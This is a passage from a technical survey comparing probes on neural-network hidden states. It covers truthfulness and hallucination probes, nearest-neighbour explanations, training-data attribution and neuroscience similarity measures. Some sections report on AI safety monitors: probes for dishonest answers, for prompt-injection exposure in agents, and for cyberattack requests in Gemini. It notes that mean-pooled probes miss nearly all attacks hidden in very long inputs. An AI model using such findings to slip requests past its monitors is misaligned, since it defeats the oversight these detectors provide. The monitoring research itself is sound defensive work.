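The same experiments show that a linear probe can find useful directions in an embedding that is almost useless for finding similar texts. Electra, an encoder trained to spot replaced words, had the best linear score of the three at 76.9. Dervishi and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a small pooling network to produce embeddings for search, where cosine similarity determines which passages match a query. Electra scored 0.0 on retrieval, BERT 19.2 and CrossBERT 40.7.

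Schiekiera and colleagues tested neighbourhoods in decoder-only models without using labels. In one task, each model repeatedly saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. In the other, it named five associated words freely. The researchers compared nouns by the cosine similarity of their response counts, which gave every noun a second list of neighbours. The overlap between the two lists is

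overlap = (number of words in both lists) / k

With forced choices, the overlap rose from 0.20 at k = 5 to 0.29 at k = 200. Relative to chance, however, agreement was strongest among the closest words. Chance overlap is k/4,999, so the overlap was about 200 times chance at k = 5 but only about seven times chance at k = 200. Free association gave a lower overlap, 0.18 at best.

Averaging the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models gave a stronger match, with overlaps of 0.51 to 0.56. A noun's nearest neighbours in one model therefore resemble its neighbours in other models more than they resemble the words the model itself selects. This suggests that the neighbourhoods are not accidents of one network's training, though most of them do not show up in its associations.

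### AUROC

Researchers who use probes as detectors, for instance to flag false statements, usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A probe scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. The curve plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged at every possible threshold.

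The area under it equals the share of positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly, counting ties as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₊ n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Suppose three false statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs, seven are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.78.

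AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common positives are, but both matter in use. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs raises about 100 false alarms for each harmful input. Monitoring studies therefore often also report recall, the share of positives caught, at a fixed low rate of false alarms.

### Truthfulness within one benchmark

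Most work on whether language models encode the truth of a statement uses linear probes. *LUMOS* (2026) follows a typical procedure. It takes the last token's hidden state for a question with a right or wrong answer, standardises the coordinates and fits a logistic regression at each layer. It then picks the layer with the best AUROC on development data and scores that probe on separate test questions.

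Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared linear probes with small neural networks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement. Each of the four data sets had 400 items, with equal or nearly equal numbers of truthful and false ones. The ranges below cover the three models, each at its best layer:

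| Data set | Linear probe AUROC | Neural network AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (tempting misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| HaluEval (answers based on a supplied passage) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

The neural network's AUROC was never more than 0.01 above the linear probe's, so a single direction carries nearly all the information that either probe could use to rank the answers. The gap in accuracy could be larger, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. On the synthetic facts, the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 93.3 per cent, while the neural network's accuracy was 98.8 per cent. The linear probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, but its cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

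On the three data sets other than the synthetic one, the best linear probes were near the middle of Llama and Mistral, at blocks 13 to 18 of 32, but about 70 per cent of the way through Qwen, at blocks 19 and 20 of 28. Aiersilan also measured class separation without fitting a probe, by dividing the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes. This ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off around the depth where the probes did best, so the separation is visible in distances as well.

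The scores are less impressive than they look. Each test set had only about 80 items, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Choosing the best of 29 or 33 layers also raises the reported scores slightly. The 200 true statements in the synthetic set draw on only 78 facts, so a random split can put statements of the same fact in both the training and the test data.

The near-perfect HaluEval scores may reflect how well an answer fits the supplied passage more than any general representation of truth. A single measure of how widely attention spreads across the text in the model's first block had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on that data set. All the probes were also trained and tested on the same data set, and truthfulness probes often do much worse when the inputs change.

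Extra flexibility can reduce a probe's score. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether hidden states show that an AI agent has read text containing planted instructions. On held-out data, linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.964 over four layers (range 0.948 to 0.972), while neural-network probes on the same single layers scored between 0.892 and 0.947. Joining three neighbouring layers lowered the linear average to 0.956.

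### SVMs and class means beside logistic regression

A few studies run distance-based probes on the same hidden states as logistic regression. The most detailed, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares a linear SVM, a difference-of-means probe, logistic regression and a small neural network on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. On the animal statements, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. With the model's weights replaced by random numbers, the scores were between 0.50 and 0.58, so the words in the statements alone do not explain the perfect scores.

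The choice of probe mattered less in more capable models. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the differences between probes were negligible for Llama-2-13B-Chat and more capable models.

The SVM did have an advantage on question answering. When trained on the factual statements and tested on two question collections, it had the best AUROC and the best calibration: its probabilities most closely matched how often answers were correct. Platt scaling, the extra step that converts SVM scores into probabilities, may explain part of the better calibration. It is unlikely to explain the better AUROC, because it barely affects ranking.

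Bao and colleagues then used the SVM to filter answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3 per cent of the answers were correct. The SVM accepted 80.3 per cent of all the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept about 93 per cent of the correct answers, but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

In other comparisons, SVMs and logistic regression mostly perform about equally well. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), these two were the most accurate probes for true and false statements, difference of means was reasonably accurate, and a neural network did worse. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) used SVMs and logistic regression to detect thoughtful reasoning in three models, and both showed the same patterns across layers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes SVM and class-mean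 probes to check whether its conclusions depend on the choice of probe.

None of these studies includes k-NN, and there is very little evidence on how it compares with other probes on decoder-only models. For these models, there is some evidence that a linear SVM matches logistic regression and occasionally beats it, and that class means are a usable but sometimes weaker substitute. The dominant coordinates in many language models are a reason to expect k-NN on raw hidden states to do worse than a linear probe, but a direct comparison is missing.

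### When positive examples are scarce

Class means are appealing when a researcher has only a few examples of the behaviour to detect, because they require no training. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared several kinds of probe with between one and ten positive examples. Their class-mean probe scores an embedding h by

score(h) = cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)

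where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean embeddings of the positive and negative examples. An attention probe instead works on all the token vectors h₁, …, h_n at once, and learns one set of weights, u, to decide which tokens matter and another, v, to score them:

score = Σ a_j (v · h_j), with a_j = exp(u · h_j) / Σ exp(u · h_i)

With one positive example, μ₊ is that example, including everything about it unrelated to the class. Averaging ten independent examples reduces the random error in μ₊ to about a third of that size.

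Negative examples are usually plentiful, so Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether probes improve when trained on far more negatives than positives. They used up to 1,750 negatives to detect spam and up to 340 to detect dishonest answers. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These figures are averaged over the five best probes, so they do not show which kind of probe needs the fewest positives.

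Doubling the number of positive examples by adding spam messages that another language model wrote from the real ones improved AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes. Larger additions clearly harmed the class-mean cosine probe, while linear probes still showed moderate gains. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive artificial messages pull the class mean away from its proper position.

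### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on several kinds of input, including texts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Their overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks.

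| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention, highest window | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling attention, highest tokens | 2.50% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

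The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe but combine the token scores differently. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token input contain an attack, they contribute only about 0.1 per cent of the average over all tokens, and the probe misses it. Taking the highest running average catches the attack, but a long harmless text has far more chances than a short one to produce a high score. The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest result.

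Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long inputs. Its overall error was 2.38 per cent, but training took 22 times as much computation. When they sent the inputs on which the rolling probe was least certain, about 8 per cent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell below that of either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Their main comparison does not include a k-NN, SVM or class-mean probe. The largest improvements in that comparison came from changing how the probes combine tokens. A distance-based probe would also have to combine tokens before it could compare two long texts.

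## Explaining one prediction by its nearest training examples

A probe's score is an average over many inputs, but a nearest-neighbour search can also help someone examine a single decision. If a network labels a photograph "basketball", the training images with the closest embeddings are a natural place to look for the reason. These images are easier to interpret than Bley and colleagues' attributions to coordinates because anyone can look at them.

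### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel replaced the output step of a trained network with a neighbour search at every layer. Their method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, uses the training data and a calibration set, a smaller group of labelled inputs that played no part in training. It classifies a new input x as follows:

1. At each layer, find the k training examples whose embeddings are closest to that of x by cosine similarity.
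2. For each candidate class j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
3. Compute the same count for every calibration input, using its true label.
4. For each class, compute p_j(x), the share of calibration inputs whose count is at least as high as α(x, j).
5. Predict the class with the largest p_j(x).

In symbols,

α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours with a label other than j)

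p_j(x) = (number of calibration inputs with α ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration inputs)

The method also outputs two measures of certainty. Credibility is the largest p_j(x), and it is low when the training data give little support to any class. Confidence is 1 minus the second largest p_j(x), and it is high when the training data give little support to the second-ranked class.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so each input has 15 neighbours. Ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 13. The method then treats a clear photograph and a blurred one like this:

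| Image | Class | Neighbours in the class | α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Cat | 12 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Clear | Dog | 2 | 13 | 0.1 |
| Clear | Horse | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Blurred | Cat | 6 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Blurred | Dog | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Blurred | Horse | 4 | 11 | 0.1 |

Both predictions are "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, but credibility is 0.5 for the clear photograph and only 0.2 for the blurred one.

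A credibility of 0.5 means that half of the calibration images had no more support for their true labels than this image has for "cat", not that the prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, rejecting everything with a credibility below 0.1 will discard at most about a tenth of them.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on three image collections, where its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the network's own. They then gave two of the networks inputs unlike their training data, and compared average credibility with the network's largest softmax probability:

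| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Credibility | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

They summarise credibility as below 10 per cent and softmax probability as 20 to 50 per cent, but credibility stayed below 10 per cent only for the handwritten digits. The comparison also slightly favours credibility, because with ten classes the largest softmax probability cannot fall below 10 per cent. These averages do not show how well each measure separates unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, which is what matters for detecting them.

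Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the method has limited robustness to inputs deliberately altered to mislead it.

### Which words matter

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used the same neighbour searches to measure how much each word contributes to a text classifier's prediction. They define conformity as the share of neighbours, over all layers, that belong to the predicted class. The importance of a word w is the drop in conformity when they delete it:

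importance(w) = conformity(x) − conformity(x without w)

For example, with four layers and k = 75, each text has 300 neighbours. If 285 of them are positive for a film review, and 210 are positive for the same review without "charismatic", the word's importance is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

On film reviews averaging about 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 when the network's softmax probability replaced conformity and 5.32 for a gradient-based method. Wallace and colleagues also inserted "terribly" into 66 positive examples, in phrases such as "terribly impressive", where it strengthens the praise. They ranked the words in each example from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with softmax probability and 1.1 with gradients, so the last two methods usually ranked it as the most negative word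 or close to it.

These results suggest that conformity matches human reading better, which does not mean that it describes the network accurately. If deleting "terribly" changes the network's output, the word affects the output, whatever a person thinks of it. Conformity may also miss real effects, because it changes only when the embedding moves far enough to gain neighbours from another class. Wallace and colleagues found this failure in reviews that express the same opinion several times. Deleting any one expression hardly changes the neighbours, so the method may give no word much importance.

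### Finding faults in models and data

Neighbours can suggest why a model makes a mistake. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". Stock and Cissé had earlier presented this as an example of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air that looked like the football. Papernot and McDaniel therefore suspected that the ball had contributed to the prediction. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players in white clothes on green lawns.

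The crop is better evidence of what caused the prediction than the neighbours are. Papernot and McDaniel searched only within the predicted class, so the neighbours would have been basketball pictures whatever the cause. Cropping the image changed the output, which supports a role for the ball but doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) looked for faults in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from superficial patterns, known as artefacts. Wallace and colleagues had already found that "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction example that contained it.

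Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs and retrieved the nearest training pairs for its mistakes. One pair that BERT wrongly called a contradiction had neighbours that were full of colour words and mostly labelled as contradictions. LIME, which estimates each word's effect by altering the input, confirmed that BERT was relying on the colour words. Training on a larger set, in which people had minimally edited the sentences to change the correct label, removed this problem, but BERT then associated "not" with contradiction. Its accuracy on entailment pairs containing a negation fell by 10 per cent.

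The same approach can find wrong labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the training pairs, then ran BERT on separate development pairs. Whenever BERT's prediction differed from the label of the nearest training pair, they flagged that training pair. This found 73 per cent of the wrong labels (about 122 of 167), and 84 per cent of the flagged pairs were mislabelled. To find as many by starting with the pairs with the highest training loss, they would have had to check about 65 per cent of the data. Random errors like these may be easier to find than human annotators' mistakes, which tend to involve ambiguous sentences.

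### Networks that decide by neighbours

Another option is to build a network whose predictions come from stored examples in the first place. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, describe such a design, called NN-kNN. Each stored example i has a learned radius b_i and a learned weight v_i. If d_i is its distance from the input, with learned weights on the coordinates, the score for class c is

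score(c) = Σ v_i s(b_i − d_i)

where the sum runs over the stored examples of class c. The function s is close to 1 for examples well inside their radius and close to 0 for those outside it. All the steps are differentiable, so the network can learn its embeddings together with the radii and weights.

With small convolutional networks, NN-kNN scored 68.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86.7 per cent on house numbers, compared with 68.9 and 87.5 per cent for an ordinary network of the same kind. Ordinary k-NN on that network's frozen embeddings scored 64.7 and 86.9 per cent, so NN-kNN did better than ordinary k-NN on CIFAR-10 but not on house numbers. These networks are far less accurate than the best ones for CIFAR-10, and the results may not carry over to larger models.

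Each term in the sum is exactly what one stored example contributes to the score, so the sum explains the prediction more faithfully than neighbours retrieved afterwards. However, the explanations are not always easy to understand. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active example was "I loved this film", but the next was a negative review with little obvious connection. Ye and colleagues left a formal evaluation of interpretability to future work. The sum also leaves out the influence each example had in training the layers that compute the embeddings.

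### Whether the neighbours caused the prediction

Rajani and colleagues describe neighbours as the training examples "responsible for" a prediction. Similarity alone cannot establish this causal claim. A training example influenced a prediction if training the model without it would have changed the prediction.

In the linear SVM on the toy data, the training example nearest to a point has no influence on its prediction, but a more distant one does. The unlabelled point q = (1, 3) is 1 unit from the boundary, and its nearest neighbour is (0, 2). Removing (0, 2) and refitting the SVM changes nothing, because that point is not a support vector. Removing (3, 1) instead, which is twice as far from q and belongs to the other class, moves the boundary from x = 2 to x = 2.5 and increases q's distance from it to 1.5.

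Some tests of neighbour explanations check only whether the neighbours are good predictors of the network's output, not whether they caused it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), for example, proposes checking whether inputs with the same nearest example also receive the same prediction.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested another minimum requirement, that the ranking of training examples should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Rankings by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed. Rankings that used all the layers joined together failed, because on some data sets the trained and random networks produced rankings that correlated above 0.7. This failure is a concern for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which also uses early layers, although it searches each layer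 separately.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

The direct test is to remove a prediction's neighbours from the training data, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, did this for 500 test images of handwritten digits and 500 from CIFAR-10, removing between one and 20 neighbours each time. At most 1 per cent of predictions changed for the digits, compared with 19 to 23 per cent for CIFAR-10.

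Removing the neighbours probably did not cause the changes in prediction on CIFAR-10. Removing a single image changed 21.2 per cent of predictions and removing 20 changed 19.5 per cent, whereas a real effect should grow with the number removed. The average loss on the test images also fell after removal, although losing helpful examples should have raised it. Retraining a network usually changes some predictions even on identical data, and Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control runs that would measure this.

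Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, did include a control. They also compared neighbours with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of a training example z on the loss L for a test example:

change in test loss per unit of extra weight on z ≈ −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For 50 test examples in each of two tasks, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained a BERT model, and measured the average change in the probability of the originally predicted class:

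| Examples removed | Film reviews, 50 | Film reviews, 500 | Inference, 50 | Inference, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Highest influence score | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |

The 500 nearest examples matter as a group. But removing the 50 nearest reviews by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 random ones, so the handful of neighbours a person would look at may have had almost no influence. Part of the effect of removing 500 could come from removing so many examples of one class. Removing 500 random examples of the predicted class would test this.

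Rajani and colleagues also ran a removal test, but they measured overall performance. Removing the 10 per cent of training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours lowered BERT's performance by 4.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for random pairs. This suggests that frequently retrieved examples are useful to the model, but it does not show that any single prediction depends on its own neighbours.

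The most influential examples can look unlike the input. In *RelatIF* (2020), a network had to identify the language of the surname Vasyukov. Influence functions selected Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. When the method measured influence relative to an example's effect on the whole model, it selected names such as Gasyukov and Tzayukov. A person would probably find the second list more convincing, even though the first had higher estimated influence.

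Convincing neighbours are weak evidence that those training examples influenced the prediction. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared ways of tracing generated images to training images. General-purpose image encoders, which use no information about the generator, ranked plausible images at the top but did relatively poorly in removal tests. In one example from *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), a generator still drew a car after it was retrained without the most similar images according to CLIP. When it was instead retrained without the images chosen by an attribution method, it drew something between a car and a horse.

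Neighbours remain popular partly because finding them takes little computation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test example to compute influence functions over five layers of BERT, but less than 0.0001 seconds to compute similarities. Retraining takes far longer. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of leave-one-out evaluation require hundreds of training runs. Retraining is also a noisy standard because randomness in training affects the measured effect of removing one example, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

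Newer methods estimate influence much more accurately. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates how a small change in the weight of each training example would carry through every step of training. Its predictions of the effect of removing a random 1 per cent of the data correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining, while the correlations for other methods were often below 0.4. Its accuracy declined when more data were removed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflows numerically over thousands of pretraining steps, and that scores from stabilised versions still need checking against retraining.

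## How the probes compare with multivariate pattern and similarity analyses

Neuroscientists also study what patterns of activity encode. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) fits classifiers to patterns of brain activity, so it is a form of probing. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no classifier. It tabulates the distances between each system's responses to different stimuli, then compares the tables of two systems. Machine-learning researchers often use a related method called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

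### MVPA is probing applied to brains

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The signals from all the voxels in a region form a vector, as the activations in a layer do. Traditional analyses tested each voxel separately, so they missed information in the relationships between voxels. Suppose the signals from two voxels rise and fall together over a wide range, but the first is always slightly higher than the second for faces and slightly lower for houses. The difference between the signals is then enough to tell faces from houses, although neither signal is much help alone.

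According to *MVPA-Light*, a paper on a software toolbox, researchers were already classifying electrical brain signals in the 1980s. The study that first popularised MVPA came in 2001, when Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people as they looked at pictures. There were eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The analysis had four steps:

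1. Divide the 12 scanning runs into even and odd ones.
2. In each half, compute one pattern of response per category across the voxels of a region on the underside of the brain.
3. Subtract each voxel's mean response over all categories.
4. Take the pattern for one category, such as chairs, from the even runs. Correlate it with the odd-run patterns for chairs and for one other category, such as shoes. The comparison is correct if the correlation with chairs is higher.

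This is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, where the even-run pattern is the query and the bank holds two odd-run patterns. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each pattern's own mean. Because the bank holds only one pattern per category, the rule is also a nearest-class-mean probe.

The rule was right in 96 per cent of pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Choosing among all eight categories is harder because the rule must favour the correct category over each of the seven others. If those comparisons were independent, it would do so about 75 per cent of the time.

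To test whether the brain recognises each category in its own specialised area, Haxby and colleagues repeated the analysis without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Accuracy was still 94 per cent. With only the voxels that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83 per cent, and it was better than chance for every category except shoes. Weak responses therefore also carried information about the categories.

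Later work applied other probes to brain data. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* describes a reanalysis of the 2001 data with one SVM for each pair of categories. The reanalysis used 96 patterns per person, one for each category in each run, and always tested the SVMs on a run they had not seen. Patterns from the same run can share noise, so holding out whole runs serves the same purpose as keeping near-duplicates on one side of a split. *Measures of Neural Similarity* used k-NN, a linear SVM and naive Bayes on two more fMRI data sets.

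Linear classifiers dominated the first decade of multivariate pattern analysis, according to the review *What Makes a Pattern?* by Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012). They used simulations and brain data to show that nonlinear classifiers can extract different information, about interactions within a small region.

Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, applied multivariate pattern analysis to an artificial network, so their study is a probing experiment. They trained the network on six categories of photographs from an earlier fMRI study and analysed the layer that encoded objects. The results matched those of Haxby and colleagues and also those of a 2002 study that had seemed to contradict them. Because a single network can produce both sets of findings, neither set is enough to establish how the brain organises objects.

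### Comparing tables of distances

A classifier fitted to one person's voxels can't be applied directly to another person's brain or to a network, because the coordinates don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances. Its central object, described by Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) in *Representational geometry*, is the representational dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between a system's responses to every pair of stimuli. Two systems given the same stimuli have tables of the same size, however many neurons or units each has.

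For embeddings h₁, …, h_n, the table and the score are

D(i, j) = ‖h_i − h_j‖

RSA = ρ(D₁, D₂)

where D₁ and D₂ are the tables for the two systems, and ρ is a correlation over the n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Researchers usually choose Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. For the six labelled toy points, the table is:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
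|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| A (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 4.12 |
| A (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.61 |
| B (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| B (4, 0) | 4.00 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.00 |
| B (4, 3) | 5.00 | 4.12 | 3.61 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0 |

The mean distance is 1.61 within class A, 2.22 within class B and 3.63 between the classes. To measure how well the classes explain the whole table, we can compare it with an artificial table that has 0 for every pair in the same class and 1 for every other pair. The Spearman correlation between the two tables is 0.78. RSA needs labels only for this kind of comparison, not for comparing two networks.

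CKA compares tables of dot products instead. Let X be the matrix with one embedding per row, after subtracting the mean embedding, and let K_X = XXᵀ, so that K_X(i, j) is the dot product of embeddings i and j. With Y and K_Y for the second system,

CKA = Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖)

where the sum runs over all i and j, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. Other kernels can replace the dot product, but the linear version is the simplest and most common.

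Distances and centred dot products contain the same information, since

D(i, j)² = K_X(i, i) + K_X(j, j) − 2K_X(i, j)

but the two scores weight it differently. RSA with ranks gives every pair equal influence, while CKA gives more influence to large entries. For example, stretching the toy data's second coordinate by a factor of ten, as in an earlier section, gives an RSA score of 0.53 and a CKA of 0.41 between the old and new versions. A straight line separates the classes perfectly in both.

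CKA can also be high for unrelated systems. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Murphy and colleagues showing that CKA is biased towards its maximum when there are few inputs and many coordinates. If two systems each assign 10,000 random numbers to each of 100 inputs, the vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular in both systems, and the CKA between the systems is about 0.99. With 100 random numbers per input, it is about 0.5. A k-NN or SVM probe tested on new inputs would perform at chance on either system.

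### What each method discards

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, order methods by how much of the recorded activity they discard:

| Description | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Brain map | Each neuron's location and responses | Nothing |
| Activity profiles | Each neuron's responses | Locations |
| Distance table | Distances between stimuli | Which neurons the distances come from |
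| One linear decoder | Each stimulus's position along one direction | All other directions |

The linear SVM on the toy data gives (0, 0) and (0, 2) the same score, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. The distance table is enough to redraw all six points, though the drawing may be shifted, rotated or mirrored.

Anyone with the distance table and the labels can run both probes without seeing the embeddings. Leave-one-out k-NN looks up the smallest entries in each row. An SVM needs only dot products, which the distances determine once the embeddings are centred. RSA and CKA scores contain much less information than the tables, because each score reduces two tables to a single number.

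Several linear decoders together can recover information that a single one discards. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that, for K stimuli, at most K − 1 decoders with independent directions are enough to determine the distance table. Two are enough for the toy data because the points have two coordinates.

### The assumptions about noise

Showing a person the same picture twice produces two different patterns of brain activity. Distances in the table indicate how easily a decoder can tell two stimuli apart only under certain assumptions about this noise. In the simplest case, the noise is bell-shaped, independent across neurons, equally large in every neuron, and the same for every stimulus. If its standard deviation is σ and the average patterns of two equally common stimuli are δ apart, the best possible classifier has an error rate of

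Φ(−δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the toy points (1, 1) and (3, 1), which are 2 apart, would be confused 16 per cent of the time. For (0, 0) and (4, 3), which are 5 apart, the rate would be 0.6 per cent.

Real neurons usually violate these assumptions. Their responses vary more when they fire faster, but taking the square root of the firing rates roughly corrects this. Noise is also correlated between neurons, so Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen recommend estimating the noise covariance and whitening with it, which makes the noise equal in all directions. The whitening described earlier for embeddings instead equalises the variance of the data, including the signal.

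Even a table of exact distances between average patterns omits some differences between stimuli. If two stimuli produce the same average pattern but one produces more variable responses, the distance between them is zero and no linear decoder can separate them. A Gaussian SVM could still do better than chance, because responses far from the average would more often come from the stimulus with more variable responses.

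Noise also inflates distances. With P neurons and noise of variance σ² in each, the expected squared distance between two measured patterns is δ² + 2Pσ². Two stimuli with identical true patterns would therefore appear about 14 apart if P = 100 and σ = 1. The remedy is to measure each pattern twice, in independent halves of the data, and compute

c(i, j) = (r_i − r_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r′_i − r′_j)

Here r and r′ are the patterns from the two halves, and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out. The estimate is sometimes negative, unlike a true squared distance, but on average it is zero when the true distance is zero.

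This calculation is a held-out linear probe. The first difference, multiplied by Σ⁻¹, is the direction that linear discriminant analysis would use to distinguish stimulus i from stimulus j. The second difference measures how far apart the two stimuli are along that direction in new data. A table of these estimates therefore contains one probe result for each pair of stimuli.

A frozen network normally gives the same embedding every time it processes the same input, so these formulas do not apply to it directly. Any two different embeddings can in principle be told apart, however close they are. To interpret distances as ease of discrimination, a researcher has to choose another source of variation to treat as noise, such as the differences between photographs of the same object.

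### CKA as an average over linear probes

Probes measure what a classifier can predict. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA is also a measure of prediction, although RSA and CKA look like measures of shape. Linear CKA is the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems over random tasks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

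A task is a vector z with one target number for each of the n inputs. The readout of the first system is Xw, and its weights w are chosen to maximise

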